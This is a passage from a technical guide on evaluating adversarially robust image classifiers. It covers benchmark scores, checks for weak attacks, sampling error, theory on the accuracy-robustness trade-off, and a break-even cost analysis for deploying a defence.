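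Other entries have fallen further. A defence built on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with images prepared against the model it was based on. Engstrom and colleagues' attack on adversarial logit pairing caused an even larger drop.

Several newer models score higher than RobustBench's leaders but are not on its leaderboards. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, using a very large model and a huge number of extra training images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised the ImageNet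 robust accuracy to 71.54%.

These are AutoAttack scores, so an adaptive attack might lower them. A drop like MeanSparse's seems less likely, because the models rely on adversarial training and have no added step that flattens the gradient. If the scores hold up, the ImageNet results are about 12 points above the RobustBench leader, which is a large improvement.

### Results that can't be right

An evaluator can detect some weak attacks without knowing how to build a better one. One sign is hardness inversion, in which measured robust accuracy rises as the attacker gains freedom. If a model scores 40% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8, and 45% when the limit is 16, the true score at 16 can't be above 40%. The attack must have missed errors at 16 and may have missed some at 8 too.

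The usual cause is a misleading gradient. A program that follows it can get stuck or step past an error that a shorter step would have found. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that rest on the same logic:

- An attack that takes many steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack had not finished.
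- An attack that uses the gradient should do better than one that doesn't, and better than one that tries random changes.
- With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, if only by turning the picture into one of a different class.
- When every colour value can move by half its range, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn any picture plain grey.

One RobustBench entry, a network called k-Winners-Take-All, shows the value of the third check. It scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a further evaluation, which mostly repeated the gradient-free Square Attack from 30 starting points. Talluri's program automates a similar check by comparing white-box and black-box results before the full evaluation begins.

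The results in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) follow the expected order, and the baseline is well matched. Durgule trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and attacked each version at two max-norm budgets, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
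| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Neither defended model does better against the larger budget than against the smaller one. The defences lower clean accuracy by 5.6 and 7.2 points, and the model that loses the extra 1.6 points is much better protected against the larger changes. However, Durgule used the same kind of 20-step attack for training and testing. Carlini and colleagues warn that this tends to overstate robustness, because a model can adapt to the attack it trained on.

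Measured robust accuracy also depends on how an evaluator combines several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 photographs and another fools it on 30 different ones. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who has both can use whichever one works, which leaves 40%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to count a photograph as safe only if none of the attacks fools the model on it.

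Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass everything on their list.

### Defences that refuse to answer

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The classifier's accuracy on the inputs the detector accepts may not fall at all, but the defence still loses the ordinary inputs that the detector rejects.

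Suppose a classifier labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, and a detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Ordinary photographs rejected | Accuracy on photographs it answers | Correct answers among all ordinary photographs | Attacked photographs that get a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
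| 1% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 60% |
| 5% | 96.3% | 91.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 78.0% | 10% |

As the detector gets stricter, the accuracy in the second column rises because many of the photographs it rejects are difficult ones that the classifier would have misclassified. The third column shows that, at the strictest setting, users lose 17 correct answers in every hundred photographs. Reporting only the second column would make the defence appear to improve accuracy.

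The opposite mistake is to count every rejection as a success against the attacker without measuring how many ordinary inputs the detector also rejects. A detector that rejected every input would then score as perfectly robust.

Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has one point for each threshold and plots the share of attacked inputs rejected (vertical axis) against the share of ordinary inputs rejected (horizontal axis). A good detector's curve rises steeply near the left edge, where the detector rejects many attacked inputs but few ordinary ones. The Biggio spam experiment used a curve of this kind.

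The attacks used to measure the curve have to be adaptive. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for an input that both fools the classifier and has a low suspicion score, and the best input may differ from one threshold to the next. Testing the detector on attacks designed for the classifier alone would overstate the robustness gained.

Noisy inputs need a separate test. Carlini and colleagues note that some systems can acceptably reject very noisy images, while others can reject attacks but must still handle ordinary noise. A detector that flags noise as an attack would be a poor choice for a camera used at night.

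### Sampling error

A cost of one point can be real or a product of the particular photographs in the test set. Testing both models on the same photographs makes it easier to tell, because the photographs that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Only the disagreements matter. Let *b* be the number that only the baseline labels correctly, *c* the number that only the defended model labels correctly, and *n* the size of the sample. Then

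$$\text{cost} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The standard error measures how much the estimated loss in accuracy would typically vary from one sample to another. About 95% of intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contain the true value.

Of the two WideResNet-28-10 models on RobustBench, the defended one classifies 109 fewer of the 10,000 photographs correctly. The leaderboard doesn't list their individual errors, but if only the baseline is right on 309 photographs and only the defended model is right on 200, the defended model's accuracy is 1.09 points lower, with a standard error of 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference is about 0.65 to 1.53 points, so the defended model is very probably less accurate. If the evaluator had tested each model on a separate sample of 10,000, the interval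 would have been wider, from about 0.4 to 1.7 points.

With only 1,000 photographs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.3 to 2.5 points, so the evaluator could not tell whether the defence reduced accuracy at all.

Robustness tests often use small samples because attacks are slow to run. RobustBench's documentation uses 5,000 photographs for ImageNet, where the top two models have robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. In a sample of that size, the difference is six photographs. Unless the two models disagree on fewer than ten photographs in total, chance could easily explain which one ranks first.

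*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test photographs and three kinds of attack, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. With 2,500 photographs and a robust accuracy near 70%, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to 1.8 points either way. The researchers rightly retested the competing models on their own sample too, because comparing a new model's score on a small sample with a competing model's published score could show a gain that doesn't exist.

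Training also adds random variation, because the same method produces a slightly different model each time. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reports results for models trained five times each. The best defended models were less accurate than two leading undefended ones. The gap was more than one standard deviation of the first undefended model's results, and more than two of the second's. If defended and undefended models vary equally between runs, a gap of one standard deviation between two averages of five runs could well be chance, while a gap of two probably isn't. This variation matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether a training method reduces accuracy, but not to one who will deploy a particular trained model.

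None of these intervals account for the possibility that the attack was too weak. MeanSparse's AutoAttack score of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 has a sampling error of about 0.8 points either way, but the adaptive attack lowered the score by 2.2 points on the same test set. Testing on more images would have narrowed the interval but not moved it toward the lower score.

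## Finding out whether the loss can be avoided

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by six points. If a better-trained model could be just as robust while losing only two, the company has no good reason to accept six. But researchers have proved that high accuracy and robustness are incompatible on some problems, so better training can't remove the loss there. They disagree about whether classifying photographs is one of these problems, but the loss on benchmark photographs has shrunk enough since 2017 to show that some of it was avoidable.

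### A problem that forces a loss

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which every very accurate classifier is easy to attack. Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

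The first feature is a strong cue that matches the label with probability *p*. The other *d* features are weak cues, each normally distributed with a mean a small distance η from zero, on the label's side. Tramèr and Boneh used similar data to compare two attack classes, and there too, a max-norm attacker could shift all the weak cues at once.

With *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong cue is right 95% of the time, but the average of all the weak cues has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak cues.

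If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η, that average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong cue hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

Using both kinds of cue doesn't solve the problem. The table shows how often each combination occurs, counting the weak cues as wrong once the attacker has shifted them.

| | Both right | Only weak cues right | Only strong cue right | Both wrong |
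|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked inputs | 0% | 0% | 95% | 5% |

The shifted weak cues have exactly the distribution that weak cues normally have in the other class. When the strong and weak cues disagree, the classifier therefore can't tell an ordinary input with a wrong strong cue from an attacked input with a right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 1% of ordinary inputs wrong. Disagreements make up 5% of ordinary inputs, so it can side with the strong cue in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, 95% of inputs are disagreements, and the classifier is right only when it sides with the strong cue. A fifth of 95% is 19%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. (It could gain a little under attack by contradicting both cues when they agree, but this would cost far more clean accuracy.)

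In general, if the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy by using the strong cue alone. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points.

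Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when the weak cues are slightly more informative, ordinary training of a common type of linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. No amount of data would recover the lost clean accuracy without giving up robustness.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The bound holds for any classifier, including one whose designer knows the distribution perfectly. It does depend on four features of the problem:

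- **The strong cue is sometimes wrong.** If *p* were 1, a classifier could use the strong cue alone and be perfect on both counts.
- **The budget is at least 2η.** With a budget of 0.015 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak cues would still be right about 93% of the time under attack, and 99.9% without one. With 40,000 weak cues, it would be right 99.9% of the time in both cases.
- **The attacker can shift all the weak cues at once.** A max-norm budget allows this, but an attacker who could change only a few features would barely move the average.
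- **The input contains no other reliable cue.** Tsipras and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed a problem with no classifier that is both robust and very accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect with real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were very weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose relation to the label was weaker than a certain threshold. When they let an ordinary classifier use more of the weakly related pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell.

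Adversarial training against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel didn't reduce the clean accuracy of a neural network trained on all ten digits. Its clean accuracy was 99.31% with ordinary training and 99.36% with adversarial training, which also gave it a robust accuracy of 95.05%. Weak cues in the data therefore don't always force a loss of clean accuracy, because a more flexible model may use other cues that are both accurate and hard to change.

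### How far apart real classes are

Accuracy and robustness are certain to conflict to some degree if two inputs with different labels lie within twice the attack budget of each other. An attacker can then move each input halfway toward the other and produce the same input from both, so no classifier can label both correctly under attack.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image datasets for pairs of nearby images from different classes. They measured the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class.

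| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (broad groups of ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differs by about 54 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 can bring two images only 16 closer, even by altering both. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels were set aside before the distances were measured.

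Yang and colleagues then proved that if every possible input of one class is at least 2*r* from every possible input of another, some classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at budget *r*. That classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. Moving an input by up to *r* leaves it at most *r* from its own class and at least *r* from every other. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. In their view, Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem differs from real images because its bell curves extend forever, so its classes overlap.

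The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. They cover only the images in the dataset, while the proof needs every image that a class could contain. Also, two images count as far apart in the max-norm if a single colour value differs a lot.

A sample from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 10,000 examples with 10,000 weak cues each, the closest pair from different classes would be more than 4 apart, far above 0.12, which is twice the attack budget. Yet no classifier for that problem has both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution unless the samples represent it well.

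The two papers are compatible because one proves that some accuracy loss is unavoidable on certain problems, while the other finds no sign of the simplest kind of conflict in the benchmark images. Neither establishes how much of the loss on photographs can be avoided.

People are sometimes cited as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since small perturbations rarely fool them. Tsipras and colleagues replied that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile details that people ignore. If so, a model could match human accuracy and be robust, but any accuracy beyond that might depend on details an attacker can change.

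### Too little data

An adversarially trained network can be both accurate and robust on the images it was trained on. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, such a network correctly labelled 99.8% of its training photographs, and about 93% of them under a ten-step attack. On new photographs, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network's accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 100% to 93.8%. The adversarially trained network was flexible enough to fit both goals, but it generalized poorly to new photographs.

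One possible reason is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form overlapping clouds of points in *d* dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of zero. They set the spread of the clouds so that a classifier built from a single example usually has a clean accuracy of at least 99%. To reach 99% robust accuracy against a max-norm budget ε, the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to

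$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the budget quadruples the data needed, and so does multiplying the number of dimensions by 16. With too few examples, every learning method does hardly better than guessing under attack.

The extra data is necessary because a classifier built from one example copies that example's noise into its weights. On an ordinary input, the effects of thousands of noisy weights mostly cancel out. An attacker can shift each feature in the direction its noisy weight makes harmful, so the effects add up. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the attacker has less to exploit. In this problem, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

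The type of model also affects how much data it needs to become robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' second artificial problem, every feature is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small perturbations. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a similar step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the data it needed to become robust.

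A shortage of data can lower clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example in which the robust solution is shaped like a staircase, while ordinary training finds a simpler solution that a few labelled points are enough to determine. With few points, the staircase fits new inputs worse than the simpler solution does. The gap in clean accuracy narrows as the training set grows, and with enough points the staircase becomes more accurate.

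The extra inputs do not need human labels. A method called robust self-training works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression. The resulting model's ordinary error is no higher than with ordinary training, and its robust error is the lowest possible. On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled photographs improved both clean and robust accuracy over standard adversarial training for every size of labelled training set. The unlabelled data seems to matter, because a version that Yang and colleagues tried with only labelled data stayed at 84% to 85% clean accuracy, about nine points below ordinary training.

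Tsipras and colleagues had seen almost the opposite pattern. When they trained on few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, perhaps because the altered images served as extra training data. The loss appeared only when they added more images and ordinary training overtook adversarial training. Their experiments stopped at the size of the standard datasets, so an evaluator who sees the loss grow over that range can't rule out that it would shrink with millions more images.

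### TRADES and the choice of balance

Standard adversarial training trains only on attacked images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy matters. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method called TRADES that does. It begins by splitting the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

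The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push across. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is 19.97%.

Zhang and colleagues gave a simple example in which natural error and robust error conflict. Inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into intervals as long as the attack budget, and the correct label alternates from one interval to the next. A classifier that always predicts the correct label has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong on half of them, and an attacker can't change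 its answer, so its natural error and robust error are both 50%.

For two classes, TRADES trains a model by solving

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The model's score *f*(*X*) is positive if the model predicts the label +1 and negative if it predicts −1. The loss φ is small when its argument is large and positive, so the first term is small when the score agrees with the correct label *Y*. The second term compares the score for the original input with the score for the attacked input *X*′, without using the correct label. It is small if the attacker can't change the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

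The larger λ is, the less the second term matters and the closer training is to ordinary training. In the striped example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows every switch, and a very small λ leads to the one that always gives the same answer. Researchers often multiply the second term by a weight instead of using λ, and a larger weight favours robustness. Yang and colleagues tested three weights against a ten-step attack.

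| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On Restricted ImageNet, raising the weight from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Raising it to 6 lowered both. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 3 improved both, so some of the accuracy loss at weight 1 was avoidable. An evaluator who tested only one weight would not have discovered this.

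TRADES doesn't always beat standard adversarial training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) report that a TRADES model reached 81.92% clean and 41.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while standard adversarial training of the same network reached 84.07% and 43.10%. With a tenth of the weight on robustness, the TRADES model's clean accuracy rose to 91.49%, but its robust accuracy fell to 3.31%.

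### More data and larger networks

In 2017, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points, to 87.3%, and gave it 45.8% robust accuracy. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy with a much larger network and far more training images. Even a perfect undefended network would be only 6.3 points more accurate than theirs on clean images, which is less than the 2017 loss, and their robust accuracy is almost 28 points higher than the 2017 network's. At least some of the loss in 2017 was therefore avoidable.

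Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of data. They predicted that it would grow slowly and plateau near 90%. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would plateau at about the same point, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels. If that is right, the attack class itself prevents any training method from gaining the last ten points.

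Scaling also takes computing power that a company may be unable to afford.

### Combining two classifiers

Another approach keeps the ordinary classifier and runs a robust one beside it. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mixes the probabilities that the two models give to each class:

$$\text{mixed probability} = \alpha \times \text{robust model's} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{ordinary model's}$$

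Even if an attacker completely controls the ordinary model's answer, that model has a weight of only 1 − α in the combined result. The robust model still determines the result if the gap between its top two answers is larger than (1 − α)/α, which is two thirds when α = 0.6.

The method works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The ordinary model can't change the result when the robust model is confident, but it has more influence when the robust model is unsure, and often corrects its mistakes. Bai and colleagues strengthened this effect by applying a formula with three adjustable numbers to the robust model's scores before mixing them with the ordinary model's. Neither network needs further training.

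On CIFAR-100, the robust model alone had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy. The combination had 83.08% clean accuracy, and 41.80% robust accuracy against attacks adapted to it. It gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy, so the robust model's level of robustness can't have required giving up most of those 7.9 points. But the company has to run two networks on every input.

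### Training methods from 2026

Hou and Liu trained one network to handle several attack strengths. A small second network takes the expected strength as input, then multiplies each group of the main network's internal values by one number and adds another. During training, the strength varied from zero to 8/255, with extra weight on zero. The second network increases the number of parameters by 4.6%.

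In their main table, Hou and Liu report a clean accuracy of 93.85% with this network set for unattacked inputs, and a robust accuracy of 45.16% at 8/255 with it set for the strongest attack. An undefended network of the same design scores 95.09% and zero. In the first setting, the defended network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 11.68%, and in the second, its clean accuracy is 87.44%. A defender rarely knows how strongly someone has attacked a particular input, a problem Hou and Liu leave to future work, so the fair comparison is between 87.44% and the 84.07% of standard adversarial training. The loss in clean accuracy relative to the undefended network is then 7.7 points instead of 11.0, and robust accuracy is two points higher than with standard adversarial training.

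The method was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With the larger of two networks, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for standard adversarial training, even though the network was given the attack strength.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that part of the accuracy loss seems to add no robustness. Some training photographs are ones that a model labels correctly but could mislabel after a very small change. Using weaker attacks on these photographs during training improved clean accuracy and had almost no effect on robust accuracy, while weakening the attacks on the other photographs reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, combines weaker attacks on the easily mislabeled photographs with a penalty that makes the model's answers change more smoothly between altered versions of a photograph.

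Fast training can also cause an unnecessary loss. Some methods save time by attacking each training image with a single step, but the model may then learn to resist only that step. Its robust accuracy against stronger attacks can fall to almost zero within a few passes through the data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by varying the step size and shortening the step when the gradient is unreliable. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA had 84.88% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM, an earlier fast method, had 74.86% and 1.90%. The classes in PathMNIST lie closer together than those in CIFAR-10, so an evaluator of a medical system shouldn't rely on distances between classes measured in everyday photographs.

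Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, took a trained network and updated only the roughly 5% of its parameters that adversarial training affects most. This method, SAFT, saves memory but usually lowers clean accuracy further. When combined with TRADES, however, it reached a clean accuracy of 87.00%, compared with 86.24% for updating every parameter, though its robust accuracy was 0.3 points lower.

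The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. The robust figures in the first row come from a 20-step attack and those in the other rows come from AutoAttack, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Method and data | Undefended, clean | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Liu, set for the strongest attack, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 84.1%, 43.1% | 87.4%, 45.2% |
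| RAAT, CIFAR-10 | not reported | 82.9%, 46.7% | 83.7%, 47.9% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-100 | not reported | 56.6%, 25.0% | 58.5%, 25.7% |
| SORA, 100 ImageNet classes | not reported | 49.4%, 15.5% | 57.3%, 18.6% |
| SAFT, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0%, 41.2% | 82.6%, 41.6% |

The comparison method is standard adversarial training in every row except SORA's, where it is N-FGSM. None of these methods removes the loss, and at least seven points of it remain wherever a figure for an undefended network is available. Most of the networks are small compared with the RobustBench leaders. A better training method seems to help less than a larger network with far more data, but a company that can't afford the larger network may still find a gain of a few points worthwhile.

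### Tests for an avoidable loss

An evaluator can look for an avoidable loss in the following ways, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Look for a better published model.** If another model of similar size beats the proposed one on both clean and robust accuracy, under the same attacks, some of the loss is avoidable today.

2. **Search for conflicting inputs.** The evaluator looks for pairs with different labels that lie within twice the attack budget of each other, and checks for labelling mistakes. If 100 separate pairs remain among 10,000 inputs, every classifier must fail on at least 100 inputs under attack. Finding no pairs proves little, as the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows.

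3. **Show people the lost inputs.** These are the inputs that the undefended model gets right and the defended one gets wrong. If people label them correctly, both before and after an attack, the inputs contain cues that survive the attack, and a better model might learn to use them. If people can't label them, the undefended model may be relying on details that an attacker can change.

4. **Compare training accuracy with test accuracy.** A defended model that does well on its training data, with and without attacks, but poorly on new data probably needs more data or a method that helps it generalise. One that does poorly even on its training data may be too small, or its training may have failed.

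5. **Change the training settings.** The evaluator tries several weights and common aids to generalisation. Yang and colleagues tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With one TRADES setting on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout also helped the undefended model, but by less than a point, so the loss shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points.

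6. **Try a larger network.** On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a small network with a TRADES weight of 6. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%, with a robust accuracy of 93.68%. With a larger network, the same weight gave 99.59% clean and 98.73% robust accuracy, and clean accuracy was no lower than with ordinary training. The small network's loss came from its size.

7. **Vary the amount of data.** The evaluator trains defended and undefended models on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the gap in clean accuracy narrows, more data will probably reduce it further. If it doesn't, adding unlabelled or synthetic inputs is still worth trying.

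8. **Lower the training budget.** In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points at a budget of 8/255, but by 2.6 points at 2/255. If the attackers in the specification can make only the smaller changes, the other ten points are unnecessary.

A change that raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy is not evidence that the loss can be avoided. When Tsipras and colleagues mixed unaltered photographs into adversarial training at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. The evaluator would have to compare the new model with others that are equally robust to know whether it is any better.

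A model that is both more accurate and more robust proves that some of the loss was avoidable. If no such model is found, the remaining loss may still be avoidable, because a new method or a larger dataset might reduce it. Only a mathematical argument about the data, or a set of genuine conflicts between inputs, can show that the loss is unavoidable. A company that can't train its own models or wait for better ones will have to accept, for now, the smallest loss among the models it can use in exchange for the defence.

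## Deciding whether the trade is worth making, and recording why

Even the most accurate model that gives the robustness a company wants may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than an undefended model does. Whether the company should use it depends on how often attackers target the model and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The break-even attack share

Let *A* be the accuracy cost of the defence and *G* the robustness gain, both in percentage points. Out of every 100 ordinary inputs, the defended model gets *A* more wrong than the baseline. Out of every 100 attacked inputs, it gets *G* fewer wrong. An ordinary error costs *c*ₒ, an adversarial error costs *c*ₐ, and a share *s* of all inputs comes from attackers. Switching to the defended model then changes the expected cost of 100 inputs by

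$$(1-s)\,A\,c_o \;-\; s\,G\,c_a$$

The first term is the harm from extra ordinary errors, and the second is the harm from attacks that the defence stops. The two are equal when the attack share is

$$s^{*} = \frac{A\,c_o}{A\,c_o + G\,c_a}$$

This is the break-even attack share. Above it, the defended model has the lower expected cost.

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended model. If the undefended model's robust accuracy is zero, the gain in robust accuracy is 75.28 points.

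| Situation | *A* × *c*ₒ | *G* × *c*ₐ | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error cost the same | 5.9 | 75.28 | 7.3% |
| An adversarial error costs 100 times as much | 5.9 | 7,528 | 0.08% |
| An ordinary error costs 10 times as much | 59 | 75.28 | 44% |
| Equal costs, but only a quarter of attacks fall in the covered class | 5.9 | 18.82 | 24% |

A share of 7.3% means one attack for about every 13 ordinary inputs, which is high for a photo album but perhaps not for a spam filter. The last row assumes the defence doesn't affect the other three quarters of attacks. If those are test-set attacks, the defended model does 5.9 points worse on them too, and the break-even share rises to 29%.

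The choice of baseline can change the break-even share more than a few points of robust accuracy do. An adaptive attack lowered this classifier's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which raises the break-even share only from 7.3% to 7.5%. The defended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, which has a robust accuracy of 63.89%, has a break-even share of 1.7% against the undefended network of the same design but 8.3% against the best undefended model.

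### Putting a price on errors

Bunzel chose not to combine accuracy loss and robustness gain into a single number, because the trade-off has two dimensions. The break-even formula does combine them, so someone has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does.

Different errors on ordinary inputs may have different costs. Gilmer and colleagues noted that designers of spam filters already allow for the greater cost of losing an important email when they decide what to train the filter for. Suppose that, per 1,000 ordinary emails, a defended filter discards two more legitimate ones and lets through five fewer advertisements. Its clean accuracy rises by 0.3 percentage points, but if a lost email costs €1 and an advertisement costs 5 cents, the defence adds €1.75 to the cost of every 1,000 emails. When errors differ in cost, the evaluator should replace *A* × *c*ₒ with the total change in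 cost per 100 ordinary inputs.

When nobody can price an error, it may help to turn the formula round and ask how much worse an adversarial error would have to be:

$$\frac{c_a}{c_o} = \frac{A\,(1-s)}{G\,s}$$

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the 5.9-point loss is worth accepting only if an adversarial error does at least about 780 times as much harm as an ordinary one. People who know the business can often judge that without exact figures. Letting an intruder into a laboratory may well be 780 times worse than making an employee show a badge. But filing a holiday picture in the wrong album is about equally harmless whether or not someone caused the error deliberately.

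### Adversarial logit pairing

A calculation like this was once made for a real defence, and the robustness figure behind it did not hold up. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the scores, called logits, that a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches a model that a photograph of a cat and its attacked version both show cats. It does not teach the model that the attacked version resembles that particular photograph. Logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between the two sets of scores:

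$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here *J* is the usual loss from adversarial training, *x*ᵢ is a clean image, *x̃*ᵢ is its attacked version, *f* gives the scores for an image, *L* measures how far apart the two images' scores are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

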